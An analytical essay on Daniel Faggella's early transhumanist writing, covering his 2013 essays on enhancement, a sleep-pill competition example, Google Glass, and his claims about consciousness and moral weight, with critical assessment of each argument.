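# Daniel Faggella's early transhumanist writing and the Sentient Potential site

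## Who Faggella was writing for, and what survives

Daniel Faggella is an entrepreneur and writer who founded the AI research firm TechEmergence and renamed it Emerj in 2018. During the 2010s he also wrote and spoke about human enhancement, consciousness and creating minds greater than human ones. This work appeared on his own site, Sentient Potential, on his personal blog, and on other sites that hosted him as a guest. His later work centres on the "worthy successor", a posthuman intelligence so capable and valuable that people should want it to take over the future from humanity. He asks researchers and policy people how to define and create one on his current podcast, The Trajectory. The early pieces start with much less radical technologies, such as phones, hearing implants and a pill that does away with most of a night's sleep.

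### The vocabulary

Transhumanism is the view that people may, and perhaps should, use technology to go beyond present human limits. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in a passage in Philosophy Now's *A Philosophical History of Transhumanism*, calls it "an outgrowth of secular humanism and the Enlightenment". He expects applied science to lengthen healthy life, extend what minds and bodies can do, and give people more control over their moods. Someone who thinks healthy adults should be free to take a safe pill that cuts their need for sleep to half an hour is a transhumanist on at least that point.

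The sleeping pill is also an enhancement (or augmentation), which is technology that raises a human capacity above its normal level. In *Would Technological "Enhancement" Make Us More, or Less, Human?*, Faggella (2013) contrasted enhancement with amelioration, his word for technology that repairs a lost or impaired function. For example, a cochlear implant that lets a deaf person hear is amelioration, while an implant that let a healthy person never forget a fact would be enhancement.

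Faggella did not always draw the line so firmly. Three months earlier, *Why Augmentation Isn't So "Far Out"* (Faggella, 2013) quoted dictionary definitions of "augment" and "enhance" that both amount to making something greater, which would include what a pair of glasses does for eyesight. One of his interview guests, the geopolitics scholar Nayef Al-Rodhan, called reading glasses and replacement knees "physical enhancement", though they are plainly amelioration in the sense used here.

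Sentience is the capacity for conscious experience, which a dog has and a thermostat presumably lacks. Some writers use the word more narrowly, for the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. People still disagree about which creatures are sentient, and ABC Radio National's *Sentience* names octopuses and bees among the current candidates. Faggella switched between "sentience" and "consciousness" in his May 2013 essay without defining either.

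Moral weight is how much a being's interests or experiences count in deciding what to do. If a town reroutes a road to spare a badger sett, but would not do so for a boulder, it gives badgers some moral weight and boulders none. It is harder to decide how much weight badgers should have against the drivers who now take the longer road.

A superintelligence is a mind that greatly outperforms the best human minds in nearly every field. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not a superintelligence, because it can only play chess. A system that outdid the best physicists, novelists and negotiators would qualify, and in principle so would a biological being with a sufficiently altered brain. A "posthuman" is any being, descended from humans or built by them, whose capacities far exceed those of any present human.

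### The debate around 2013

Transhumanism already had an anthology by the time Faggella began publishing: *The Transhumanist Reader* (More and Vita-More, 2013), a collection of "classical and contemporary" essays on the human future. In *Transhumanism*, the anthropologist Abou Farman (2022) locates the movement's core argument in the mind, though outsiders tend to associate it with bionic limbs and longer lives. As Farman describes it, transhumanists hold that the mind reduces to information, which is more basic than its biochemistry. If that is right, something other than a brain might carry a mind, and copying a person into a computer becomes at least conceivable. Many people within the movement objected to this idea. In Scientific American's *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, a self-described transhumanist hopes for cures and radical life extension but considers mind uploading ill-conceived.

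The best-known timetable came from the futurist Ray Kurzweil. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil predicted human-level machine intelligence by 2029 and the singularity, a technological upheaval after which society never returns to its old ways of life, in 2045. Kurzweil based these dates on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. In August 2013, Faggella described it as the claim that the price-performance of information technology roughly doubles every year. Ten annual doublings multiply the computing a dollar buys by 1,024, and twenty multiply it by about a million. Faggella allowed that the law had "many potential failings" and might oversimplify, but still found it "rather convincing". The law concerns only the cost of computation, so someone who accepts every doubling still needs a separate argument that cheaper computation will lead to a working memory implant, let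 alone a conscious machine.

Faggella's two 2013 essays appeared on Singularity Weblog, the site of the podcaster Nikola Danaylov. Other pieces there give a fair idea of the people he was associating with. In *Transhumanist Anders Sandberg*, Danaylov (2012) talked with Sandberg, a neuroscientist then at Oxford, about the ethics of transhumanism and the risk of arms races in enhancement. By June 2015 Danaylov had interviewed 170 experts on the singularity, found no consensus among them, and become less convinced that it would happen.

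The guest writers were no more uniform. Ruth (2014), in *Human Augmentation*, claimed to want every available upgrade, then asked what would happen if ISIS militants had the same implants, and could not decide whether the law should ration augmentation like a prescription drug or ban it. Matt Frohlich (2015), in *Transhumanism Needs to Establish a Meaning to Life*, complained that transhumanists justify themselves by happiness, freedom and meaning as though the three never conflicted. Frohlich's counterexample was Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, where the rulers condition everyone to be content but leave them without freedom or much to live for.

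Academic philosophers also disagreed about enhancement. According to IAI's *The hidden risks of Neuralink*, Julian Savulescu argued that there is a moral obligation to enhance human cognition. Bostrom and Sandberg made the more descriptive claim that people will do it anyway, because trying to improve ourselves is part of human nature. Faggella's 2013 essays are closer to Bostrom and Sandberg's position. Critics outside the movement, usually called bioconservatives, thought human nature deserved protection from this kind of enhancement.

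So the readers of Singularity Weblog had met these ideas before, but most people had not. Nichols (2015), in *Transhumanism Goes Back To Campus*, describes lecturing on transhumanism to 200 first-year students in the autumn of 2013, who reacted with shock, and then teaching a semester-long course in 2015 to seniors, who reacted in much the same way. A 22-year-old in that course had never known "any of this stuff existed". Another student admitted that talk of thinking machines used to bring R2-D2 and C-3PO to mind. Faggella had spent a good part of his August 2013 essay addressing that association, telling readers that nobody was proposing to turn them into R2-D2 or a vacuum cleaner. Although he was writing on an enthusiasts' site, he pitched the essay at people like Nichols's students.

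### From Sentient Potential to Emerj

Faggella came to the subject from psychology and sport. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board*, he earned a bachelor's degree in psychology, kinesiology and business at the University of Rhode Island in 2010 and a master's in positive psychology, the study of what makes lives go well, at the University of Pennsylvania in 2011. He was also a national martial arts champion and wrote two books on fighting tactics. None of this is training in philosophy or computer science, and the 2013 essays rely more on everyday comparisons than on the academic literature.

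Sentient Potential belongs to these first years. The author's note under the May 2013 essay directs readers to the site for his "articles and interviews with philosophers / experts". The fullest description comes from the Lifeboat Foundation, which calls it a site for an interdisciplinary approach to "moving beyond human potential". Its interviews covered moral philosophy, artificial intelligence, psychology and biotechnology, and their stated purpose was to work out the most beneficial transition beyond present human potential and to move towards it. Faggella presented the site as a conversation, but it focused more on which transition would be best than on whether to have one at all.

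Faggella also adjusted his author's notes to the audience. According to his May 2013 note, his work "focuses heavily on the transition to transhumanism". By August the note described him as working on "emerging technology and startup businesses", with a link to TechEmergence, and on the "issues and opportunities with augmenting consciousness". Two years later, for transhumanist readers, the biography beside Faggella (2015), in *Tinkering with Consciousness*, left out the startups and gave the future of human potential and cognitive enhancement as his "sole focus".

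That biography appeared on the site of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). Bostrom and the bioethicist James Hughes founded the institute in 2004, according to Future Grind's *Ethics and Emerging Technologies with Dr. James Hughes* (2018). Hughes is a leading figure among technoprogressives, who support both enhancement technology and its democratic regulation. Faggella joined the institute's new advisory board in June 2015. His seat is some evidence of his sympathies but little evidence of his standing as a thinker, because IEET (2015) listed marketers and artists as well as scientists among the board's seventeen members and described it as a "supportive group" that would promote the institute's mission and expand its community.

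TechEmergence meanwhile became his main outlet for interviews. The episode list in Play Podcasts' *The AI in Business Podcast* shows a wide range of guests and topics in 2015. Zoltan Istvan, the Transhumanist Party's candidate for US president, appeared in February. In April the sociologist Steve Fuller talked about the inequality that enhancement might bring, and two weeks later Steve Omohundro discussed how to safely build something smarter than people. Patricia Churchland spoke in May about the evolution of morality. In August the philosopher Peter Boltuc discussed whether anyone should create conscious machines, and in September David Gunkel asked how arbitrary our "moral weighing" of other entities is. By January 2016 the programme was also covering the recommendation engines behind Amazon and Pandora.

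The commercial side of Faggella's work became dominant, at least in public. VentureBeat's *Dan Fagella, TechEmergence* introduces the company as a market research platform devoted only to AI and machine learning. In the 2018 post announcing the company's new name, Emerj, Faggella wrote that he had begun writing about AI in 2012, when "nobody in the business world cared about it". He had started TechEmergence to cover the technologies that Bostrom and Kurzweil discuss, including neurotechnology and virtual reality. Business leaders began asking about applications in 2014. He had since sold an e-commerce company for seven figures to pay for what he called his life purpose.

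In the same post he wrote that the firm had put "cause first, business model second" from the start, the cause being a beneficial "trajectory of intelligence". The older biographies support part of this, since they show that he cared about what comes after present-day humans well before he had corporate clients. But in 2015 his biography at the IEET described his purpose as a global conversation about how "we should and could augment our mental capacities", which is centred on human minds. The 2018 wording is centred on post-human intelligence, so it isn't a reliable guide to what he thought in 2013.

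### The works and their dates

| Date | Work | Where it appeared | What is openly available |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 7, 2013 | *Why Augmentation Isn't So "Far Out"* | Singularity Weblog | Complete essay |
| August 13, 2013 | *Would Technological "Enhancement" Make Us More, or Less, Human?* | Singularity Weblog | Complete essay |
| Uncertain, probably before the 2018 renaming | *Explorations into the Philosophy of Transhumanism* | Book, sold on Amazon | Title and subtitle, in his biographies |
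| Posted June 25, 2015 | *Tinkering with Consciousness* | TEDxSpringfield talk, on the IEET's site | Written abstract and speaker's biography |
| September 8, 2015 | *The 5 Ps that Will Drive Transhumanism* | Singularity Weblog | Complete interview article |
| October/November 2019 | *Challenge, Enhancement & Martial Arts* | Philosophy Now, issue 134 | Opening paragraphs; the rest is for subscribers |

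The two essays from 2013 are the main sources. Both are complete and dated, and both give Faggella's views in his own words. In May he wrote about why enhancement will spread and why altering consciousness is such a grave step, and in August about why people recoil from the idea.

The book would be the obvious place to look for Faggella's philosophical sources, since its subtitle, *A Lens to the Future Through the Thinkers of the Past*, suggests that it reads older philosophers for what they can teach about the transhuman future. But Robohub's *Daniel Faggella* and the Lifeboat Foundation list it without a date or any account of its contents. Robohub still calls him the founder of TechEmergence, which suggests that the book was out before the firm became Emerj. The Lifeboat biography mentions the book and Sentient Potential but not TechEmergence. This is a weak hint of a date around 2013,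 because a short biography can leave a company out for many reasons. The subtitle alone doesn't show what the book argues, so the book can't be used as evidence of his early views.

Faggella gave the TEDx talk no later than June 2015, when it was posted. Its one-paragraph abstract gives the main claim, that tinkering with consciousness means tinkering with the basis of all moral relevance, but is too short to show how he defended it.

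The September 2015 article is complete, and Faggella wrote it, but it is hard to use as evidence of his own views because the theory in it is Al-Rodhan's. Al-Rodhan holds that power, pride, profit, pleasure and permanence drive human beings, and will drive them to change their own nature. Faggella had published a podcast interview with him on the same theme that June. The article reports the theory warmly and in places states it in Faggella's own voice, so it is hard to tell which claims are his and which are Al-Rodhan's. The podcast episodes are even harder to use this way, because they show which questions Faggella thought worth half an hour with an expert, but the answers are his guests'.

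Faggella's Philosophy Now essay, *Challenge, Enhancement & Martial Arts*, came out in 2019, the year after the renaming, so it is evidence of his views at that time. He opens by recalling that he took up Brazilian jiu-jitsu and philosophy seriously at about the same time, and proposes to use one to test ideas about the other. He singles out the value of challenge and how it bears on a productive and fulfilled life. That is a positive psychologist's question, and an awkward one for an advocate of enhancement, since a technology that removes a person's limits may also remove the point of struggling against them.

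Apart from the book, every dated piece in the table is something Faggella wrote or said as a guest, for the host's audience. He wrote the posts on Sentient Potential, and the earliest ones on danfaggella.com, for his own readers. Those posts may well contain positions he left out of a popular essay on Google Glass, so he may have had views in 2013 on questions the guest pieces don't address.

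## Why he expected human enhancement to spread

Faggella based his forecast on how people already treat their tools. In May 2013 he wrote that a technology succeeds through its utility, or its ability to "attain an end that we think we desire". He had misjudged the utility of email on phones himself. When it first appeared, he was certain that nobody would want messages bothering them everywhere, but four years later a phone without email and GPS confused him.

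He never set out the argument as a list, but the two essays of 2013 together give this one:

1. People adopt tools that serve ends they think they want.
2. Once some people or firms adopt a useful tool, rivals who hold back lose ground.
3. Devices built to repair an impaired function can also serve healthy people.
4. So enhancement will probably spread, much as phones did.

The claim about tools is the least controversial. Faggella borrowed an example from Kurzweil, who felt that part of his mind had gone missing when Wikipedia went offline in January 2012 to protest a US copyright bill. Faggella imagined that an early hunter would have felt the same about spending a day trying to catch a boar with his bare hands.

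The step from repair to enhancement needs more support. In August Faggella described eye trackers, which let paralysed people and stroke patients communicate by looking at keys on a screen. If the same device let an office worker handle email twice as efficiently, he doubted it would stay out of the mainstream. He made a similar case for exoskeletons, which engineers build to support weak limbs. If an exoskeleton doubled what a warehouse worker could move, a business that needed forty people would need only twenty. The memory implants in the May essay also start as a treatment for people with memory problems and then appeal to everyone else.

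In these examples the same device counts as amelioration or enhancement depending on who uses it. That helps Faggella's case, because a company that has already paid to develop a treatment only has to find new customers for it. But many treatments don't help healthy people. Strong glasses blur the vision of someone who already sees well. A memory implant may also fail to help a healthy brain if it works by replacing a signal that a damaged part of the brain no longer sends.

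People usually buy phones for their own use, but the warehouse owner buys the exoskeleton for a worker to wear, and half the crew lose their jobs. Exoskeletons may still spread as phones do, but because they serve the owner's ends rather than because the workers want them.

Faggella acknowledged that implants could change people in a way phones have not. He wrote that a baby from 50,000 years ago, raised today, would have essentially the same faculties as anyone else, because no tool so far has altered them. Implants that extend memory or the senses would, but he still expected people to accept them because they would be useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) gives some support to the idea that implants would extend an existing practice, since it lists eyeglasses, music lessons and meditation among the routine ways people enhance their capacities. But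 people have good reason to demand much more from an implant than from music lessons before accepting it, because reversing the decision may require another operation.

### The 30-minute sleep pill

Faggella's best example of competitive pressure is a "biotech pill" that would let workers sleep for only 30 minutes a night. In August, he wrote that once the pill became normal in one industry, other companies and eventually other industries would "likely follow suit". He didn't explain why.

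Someone who used to sleep eight hours gains seven and a half waking hours a day. Say two equal firms share a market worth 100, and workers on the pill give four of their new hours to the job, so that they work twelve hours instead of eight. If only one firm uses the pill, it does 12 hours of work for every 8 its rival does and wins 60% of the market. If both use it, they are back to 50 each. Now suppose the pill costs a firm 5, in extra wages and tired staff. The firm is left with:

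| | Rival doesn't use the pill | Rival uses the pill |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm doesn't use the pill** | 50 | 40 |
| **Firm uses the pill** | 55 | 45 |

The firm is better off by 5 if it uses the pill, whatever its rival does. The same is true of the rival, so both use it and end up with 45 each, when they could have had 50 each if neither had used it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

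The result depends on the numbers. If the pill cost a firm more than 10, neither would use it. If longer hours made goods cheaper and customers bought more of them, both firms might be better off, and the workers would still have three and a half extra free hours a day. The result also depends on the firms being free to compete in this way. Sports bodies ban performance-enhancing drugs partly to prevent this kind of competition, and a government could cap working hours or forbid employers from asking about the pill. Faggella didn't discuss such rules in either essay.

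He also conflated competition with the pressure to adopt what everyone else uses. He pointed out that an old phone isn't so bad if nobody has an iPhone, but once everyone has one, the old phone's owner misses out on things like contact sharing. That can happen even among friends who aren't competing. By contrast, a person who keeps sleeping eight hours a night can still do everything they could do before, and loses out only where someone else is trying to beat them.

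Sparrow (2015) argued in *Enhancement and Obsolescence* that if enhancements keep improving quickly, each cohort of enhanced people risks losing out to the next in an "enhanced rat race". Someone who had a memory implant fitted at 25 might be competing at 35 with newcomers who have a far better model. Pills carry less of this risk because anyone can switch to a newer version.

### Predicting enhancement and approving of it

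Sparrow's argument shows that someone can accept the forecast that enhancement will spread and still dislike where it leads. Faggella mostly kept the forecast separate from the question of whether the outcome would be good. When he wrote of an end "we think we desire", he allowed that people could be wrong about what they want. In May he noted that some people would enjoy having email everywhere and others would not. In August he rejected dogmatic stances for or against enhancement, and said that people would keep disagreeing about whether to surpass biology.

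Elsewhere his wording makes the difference less clear. In May he explained "augment" and "enhance" as a kind of "purposive betterment", so anyone who calls a memory implant an enhancement partly concedes that it makes people better. He also wrote that disabled people are "not the only ones with needs", which makes a healthy person's wish for a better memory sound like a medical need. He ended the August essay by recommending fascination over repulsion. He warned there that a dogmatic "no" would harm an open mind, but did not give the same warning about a dogmatic "yes".

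His confidence also wavered. He wrote in May that acceptance of a literal merger with machines "isn't something we can be sure about either way", but later in the same essay that enhancement would be "inevitable". In August he used "likely" instead. If enhancement is inevitable, there is little point in asking whether to allow it, only how to manage it. The May essay ends on that second question, calling for a careful "roll-out" of technologies that alter consciousness. But his premises support only "likely", because any of them can fail for a particular device.

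### Two objections

In August, Faggella replied to readers who feared turning into a vacuum cleaner. He said people associate words like "robotic" with the machines they know, just as people in the 1980s associated "computer" with machines that now seem "utterly feeble". He didn't want to become a car either, but he expected most people to think hard before refusing the chance to learn several languages, write better poetry or feel courageous at will.

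This is a good answer to people who fear becoming a crude machine, but a weaker one to people who fear they would no longer be the same person. Faggella admitted that there were "viable reasons" to question moving the self into another "shell". He also assumed that his memory enhancement would have "no negative side effects", which removes the most common reason to refuse one.

The other objection was that nobody could enhance human abilities, especially emotions and creativity. In response, he cited Feelix Growing, a European project to develop robots that respond to people with fear, sadness or joy and remember their faces. He granted that these robots were far less complex than human beings. They are also weak evidence for enhancement, since building a robot that acts afraid doesn't show how to make a person braver.

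His main reply was that people had once wrongly thought flight, a Moon landing and the four-minute mile impossible. These examples refute the claim that what hasn't happened yet never will. But Faggella listed only successes. People in 1900 also thought perpetual motion impossible, and nobody has achieved it, so his examples don't show that everything thought impossible will eventually happen.

His examples are also unlike a memory implant. When Roger Bannister ran the mile in under four minutes in 1954, he improved on the previous record of just over 4 minutes 1 second by less than 1%. The Moon landing was a much greater advance, but it fits poorly with Faggella's expectation that enhancement would spread. Twelve people walked on the Moon between 1969 and 1972, and nobody had gone back by the time he was writing. Something can be possible and still stay rare for decades if it is very expensive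 and few people have a use for it.

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns may not solve the problem of expense, because most of the cost of an implant could lie outside its computing. Suppose a memory implant costs $50,000, of which $500 is for the chip and the rest is for surgery, testing and aftercare. After ten annual doublings in price-performance, the same chip costs about 49 cents, but the patient still pays about $49,500. Faggella offered the progress from ear trumpets to cochlear implants as an example of the trend, but an ear trumpet contains no computing that could have become cheaper. Cheaper computing might still help indirectly by speeding up research on how brains store memories, but the law doesn't cover the pace of that research.

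Brain implants that already helped people move robotic limbs were better evidence. They showed that a brain can control a machine directly, so he could say that enhancement technologies may already exist and that doctors had so far used them only for amelioration. Whether they can do anything for healthy people has to be determined separately for each device.

Some critics give reasons for doubt beyond the fact that nobody has done it yet. Levin (2024), in *Transhumanism Is Dangerously Unradical*, restates an earlier book's argument that transhumanism is flawed on both scientific and philosophical grounds, and disputes its advocates' views of the mind, brain and genes. If transhumanists are wrong about how memory works, the history of flight doesn't show that they can build a memory implant.

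### What happened to Google Glass

Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a small screen and a camera, was an early test of the argument from utility. Faggella wrote in May 2013 that Glass wouldn't change the world by being "cool". He gave it a "very good chance" if it could do what Google promised, such as pulling up maps and finding prices for products the wearer was looking at. He added that if Glass didn't catch on, another company's product probably would, "and fast".

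Google put Glass on public sale in the US in 2014 for $1,500 and discontinued the consumer version in 2015. Critics were so fierce that some called its wearers "Glassholes", according to *Google Glass is about to be discontinued again* (2023). Google revived Glass for workplaces in 2017 (Road to VR, *Google Discontinues Glass Enterprise Edition Smartglasses*, 2023). The farm equipment maker AGCO used it to cut production time for some machines by up to 25%, according to PhoneArena's *Google stops sales of Google Glass to businesses* (2023). Google still stopped selling it on March 15, 2023 (Google, *Glass Enterprise Edition Announcement FAQ*, 2023).

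Being useful to the wearer wasn't enough for Google Glass to spread. Many people disliked that a stranger's glasses might be filming them, and they could make wearing Glass unpleasant. Faggella's account of adoption leaves out these bystanders, though they would matter less for a pill or an implant that nobody can see.

Smart glasses did come back. The research firm Omdia put shipments at 4.2 million pairs in the first half of 2026, more than double the year before, though the market is still small (Telecompaper, *Over 4 mln AI glasses ship in H1, Meta takes 80% of market*, 2026). Tang (2026), in *Global AI Glasses Shipments Surge 263% YoY in H1 2026*, reports even faster growth, to about 3.6 times the previous year's shipments. Schoon (2026), in *As Android XR nears, smart glasses are only getting more popular*, notes that people kept buying them through months of backlash against Meta's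 glasses.

Faggella was right that another company would succeed where Google had failed, but it took about a decade. Tang found that 96% of the new smart glasses shipped had no display, the feature that set Glass apart. Horne (2026), in *The smart glasses market has more than doubled in the last year*, links most of the growth to these cheaper, more mature models.

The argument from utility risks being true by definition if sales are the only test of whether a product was useful enough. AGCO's time savings measure usefulness independently of sales, but Google withdrew the product anyway. To predict anything about memory implants, Faggella would have needed to say beforehand how useful they must be to outweigh their price, their risks and other people's disapproval.

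### Al-Rodhan's five motives

The 2015 interview article, *The 5 Ps that Will Drive Transhumanism*, presents Al-Rodhan's broader account of why people would enhance themselves. He described man as "an emotional, amoral, egoist" whose moral compass follows perceived self-interest. He said people are born with a bias towards survival, and that when survival is at stake "all bets are off". Five motives drive people in his account (power, pride, profit, pleasure and permanence, meaning longevity), and anyone would find it hard to resist a technology that offers more of them. He expected people to alter even the brain, which he thought defines us.

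Al-Rodhan applied the motives to the three-parent embryo, a technique for avoiding faulty DNA that had recently won approval in Europe. He linked pride to the wish for a fully functional child, pleasure to helping avoid the faulty DNA, and permanence to a family's survival across generations. In Faggella's terms, the technique is closer to amelioration than to enhancement, so the motives aren't specific to enhancement.

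Power and pride add to the 2013 argument, in which utility is mostly about getting things done, because they can give people a reason to enhance themselves even when no job depends on it. But pride can also put people off a technology, since they may not want to be seen wearing something like Google Glass. Motives this broad can explain a purchase or a refusal afterwards, but they are much less help in predicting which will happen.

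Al-Rodhan's article *Brain Gain* extends the competition to countries. Richer states would be better placed to use cognitive enhancement, which could make their workers more productive and widen their lead. The sleep pill's payoffs could apply to two countries as well as two firms, but no government could ban the pill in both countries. In the interview he called for individuals, companies and states to cooperate to reduce the risks without stifling innovation.

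### Whether enhancement would remove challenge

If enhancement spreads as Faggella expected, it could leave people with less to strive for. He took up this worry in his essay on martial arts in Philosophy Now (2019). He writes that nearly every martial art aims at overcoming opponents and difficulties, including the student's own limitations. He cites Forrest Morgan's 1992 book *The Martial Way*, which calls confronting challenges positively "acknowledging your warriorship". Faggella doesn't consider martial arts a higher activity than golf or painting, but he notes that martial arts students usually learn moral standards along with physical skills.

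The essay's free opening ends before his answer, but jiu-jitsu illustrates the problem. An implant that gave a beginner a black belt's skill overnight would eliminate years of training and whatever that training does for a person's character. An implant that only doubled the speed of learning would still leave the beginner plenty to struggle against, because harder opponents would come sooner. In August 2013, Faggella had wished for something like this, which would let him study twelve topics at once, including martial arts and billiards, and improve faster at all of them.

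People could also choose to do things the hard way, as hikers do when there is a road to the top of the mountain, but the competitive pressure that spreads enhancement makes that choice harder. A fighter who refuses an implant has to face opponents who accepted one, whereas a hiker loses nothing when someone else drives up.

A reader, Paul Vitols, objected in Philosophy Now's *Letters* that putting tools into their bodies won't make people happier. He thought the excitement would soon wear off, as it does with a new tattoo, and that lawsuits from disappointed customters might stop the project. They could, but disappointment alone might not be enough. A firm whose staff sleep for half an hour a night keeps its advantage even if they are unhappy, and people can't find out that an implant hasn't made them happier until they have it.

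## Why he thought changing consciousness mattered most

Faggella expected implants to spread for the same reason phones did, but he thought they raised a much more serious moral question because they could change what people can experience. At the end of the May 2013 essay, he called tinkering with consciousness "the ultimate moral precipice" and "the most ethically significant action conceivable". He didn't explain there why consciousness should matter more than anything else.

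Faggella came closer to an explanation in his TEDx talk, "Tinkering with Consciousness: Morality & Enhancement", which went online on December 8, 2014. According to the abstract, paralysed people could already answer emails with a chip in the brain, electrodes could lift the mood of people with severe depression, and researchers were replacing parts of mammals' brains with digital devices. If nothing "matters" outside conscious awareness, he asked, doesn't tinkering with it deserve a global conversation?

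Together, the two texts give this argument:

1. Nothing matters apart from conscious experience.
2. Technology may soon alter, create or multiply conscious experience.
3. So using technology in these ways carries the highest moral stakes.

These two premises are not enough to support the conclusion. If only experience matters, then every act that matters does so by changing someone's experience. Coffee changes consciousness quite directly without being a moral precipice. A nuclear war would matter far more than an implant that made its owner slightly calmer, even though only the implant tinkers with consciousness. The technologies Faggella discusses could be so important because of how much experience they would affect, and for how long.

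### The four cases

The May essay lists four possibilities that Faggella considered "potentially plausible", and all of them are enormous.

The first is human-level consciousness made "with circuitry alone". This would increase the number of experiences by adding new minds. It might also change the kinds of experience, since a mind without a body may never feel hungry or tired.

An "infinite number of virtual realities" would mainly change the kind of experiences people have. Someone could spend the morning in ancient Rome and the afternoon on the sea floor. The number of worlds matters less than it seems, because a person with 40 years left to live can spend only 40 years in them. Virtual worlds would add minds only if their inhabitants were conscious too.

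Faggella also imagined expanding people's senses and cognition to "millions of times their present capacities". That could add new kinds of experience, such as feeling magnetic fields or seeing extra colours. It might also make experience more intense, for example by making red look more vivid, but that would be a separate change.

Finally, computers might house "trillions of living consciousnesses" and extend their lives forever. This would change the number of experiences most of all. One trillion minds is about 120 times the number of people alive today. If 1% of them were miserable, that would be 10 billion minds, more than the current human population.

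### Whether only experience matters

In *Conscious AI*, an undated Emerj article published after the company changed its name, Faggella compares kicking a vacuum cleaner with kicking a dog. The vacuum cleaner isn't affected, he writes, because it isn't aware of itself. The example makes a good case that experience is enough for a being to matter, but it doesn't show that nothing else matters. Self-awareness is also the wrong test, because a dog can feel a kick without having any concept of itself.

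The philosopher Robert Nozick gave a well-known counterexample to the view that only experience matters. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked. Many people say they wouldn't plug in for life, which suggests that they want to actually write a novel or have a friend, not just feel as if they had. A defender of the view can reply that people refuse because they distrust the machine or are attached to the lives they have. Nozick's objection also applies to Faggella's virtual worlds, which could be wonderful to experience and still leave out something people value.

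In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a review of three recent books, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) note that some philosophers think a being must be conscious to have moral status, while others deny that consciousness is either necessary or sufficient. Sinnott-Armstrong has defended the second view in earlier work.

One alternative view is that a being matters morally if it has goals and makes choices. *On the moral patiency of non sentient beings part 1*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for this partly on practical grounds, such as avoiding conflict with unconscious agents and cooperating with them. But those are reasons to treat an agent well for everyone else's sake, just as a country might keep a treaty with an enemy purely out of prudence.

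Faggella's argument could still work with the weaker premise that experience is one of several things that matter a great deal. The fate of a trillion minds would remain extremely important. But it would be harder to call changing consciousness the most significant action conceivable, because he would have to compare it with whatever else matters.

### Whether machines could be conscious

Only the conscious machines and the minds living in computers require machine consciousness. Virtual worlds and expanded senses could work with living brains.

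In October 2015, Faggella wrote in *The Case of the Conscious Machine* that few people, if any, would yet call AI conscious, but that the philosopher Peter Boltuc thought it could be one day. People still disagree about this. The neuroscientist Anil Seth wrote a paper on conscious AI and biological naturalism that drew 50 commentaries. In a TED talk quoted by MediaPost, he ties consciousness to "living flesh and blood" and suggests that AI might outdo humans in intelligence without being conscious. The philosopher Jonathan Birch is more open to the idea. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong report that he thinks it would be irresponsible to ignore the possibility that an AI system is sentient if it has the features certain theories associate with consciousness.

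The brain experiments in Faggella's abstract can't settle this. A device that replaced part of a rat's brain might restore the rat's behaviour without restoring whatever experience went with it.

If Seth is right, a computer holding a trillion copied minds would contain no experience, and by Faggella's premise nothing that happened to those minds would matter. But anyone who gave up a living brain to join them would die. The stakes would still be high, though the danger would be ending consciousness by accident rather than mistreating conscious minds.

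### Whether smarter minds feel more

Faggella wrote of expanding "senses and cognition" together but left open whether a more intelligent mind would also have richer experiences. The transhumanist philosopher David Pearce had already questioned that link in H+ Magazine's *Post-Darwinian Ethics?* (2009). Pearce criticised what he called the "dimmer-switch" model, in which simple animals are barely aware and clever ones intensely aware. He argued that the most intense experiences, above all pain, are among the oldest in evolution, whereas thinking in words hardly feels like anything. He added that whales have larger pain centres than humans and may feel worse pain.

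Bigger pain centres are only weak evidence of worse pain, but Pearce's main point is good, because a mind could become a million times better at mathematics without its toothaches getting worse. Intelligence may still widen the range of experiences, since only a creature that can think about the future can dread a diagnosis.

### Three claims about sentience

Even if all of Faggella's premises are true, they don't determine what anyone should do. Suppose someone could create a trillion minds, of which 999 billion would be happy and 1 billion just as intensely miserable. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest total of happiness minus suffering, would have a strong reason to create them, while negative utilitarians, who give priority to reducing suffering, would have a strong reason not to. Both groups could still agree that no decision has ever mattered more. Pearce argues in *Unsorted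 Postings* that a consistent classical utilitarian would even have to convert people into "utilitronium", matter arranged to produce as much bliss as possible.

To get from high stakes to advice, it helps to separate three claims:

- Sentience gives a being some moral weight.
- More sentience gives a being more moral weight.
- People ought to create more sentience.

The early texts support only the claim that sentience gives some moral weight. In the talk's abstract, Faggella called consciousness the "bedrock" of moral relevance, which would be a strange thing to say if he thought a conscious being could count for nothing. He didn't rank beings by how sentient they are in either the abstract or the May essay. He came closest in the line about capacities "millions of times" greater, but there he claimed only that such a change would be ethically significant, which could be true even if everyone's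 interests still counted equally.

Faggella also did not say that people ought to create more sentience. He listed trillions of minds as a possibility, and in the same passage wrote that pointing in any one direction as "the answer" seemed "misguided, naive and dangerous". His later criteria for a worthy successor are not evidence that he held either of the stronger claims in 2013.

Pearce held that beings with more sentience have more moral weight. In H+ Magazine, he wrote that "degree of sentience, not sapience" determines moral status, thinking chiefly of pleasure and pain. He pointed out that nobody thinks it acceptable to experiment on orphaned infants or people with advanced Alzheimer's disease, although they may be less intelligent than some animals. This is a strong argument against ranking beings by intelligence but a weaker one for ranking them by degree of sentience, because it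 works just as well if every being that can suffer has the same status.

### The utility monster

Nozick's "utility monster" is a being that gains far more happiness from resources than anyone else. Suppose nine people and a monster have 100 loaves of bread. Each person gets 1 unit of happiness from a loaf, and the monster gets 1,000. If they split the bread equally, the total is 10,090 units. If the monster eats all of it, the total is 100,000 and the nine people starve.

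This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to maximise total happiness. Someone who merely thinks the monster has more moral weight can avoid it by insisting that everyone gets enough to eat before the monster gets extra.

The reason more sentience would give the monster more weight also matters. Suppose the monster and one of the people have equally painful toothaches, and a dentist has time to treat only one of them. If the monster usually counts for more just because it feels things more strongly, the two have equal claims to treatment, since their pains are equal. If it counts for more because of the kind of being it is, the dentist should treat the monster.

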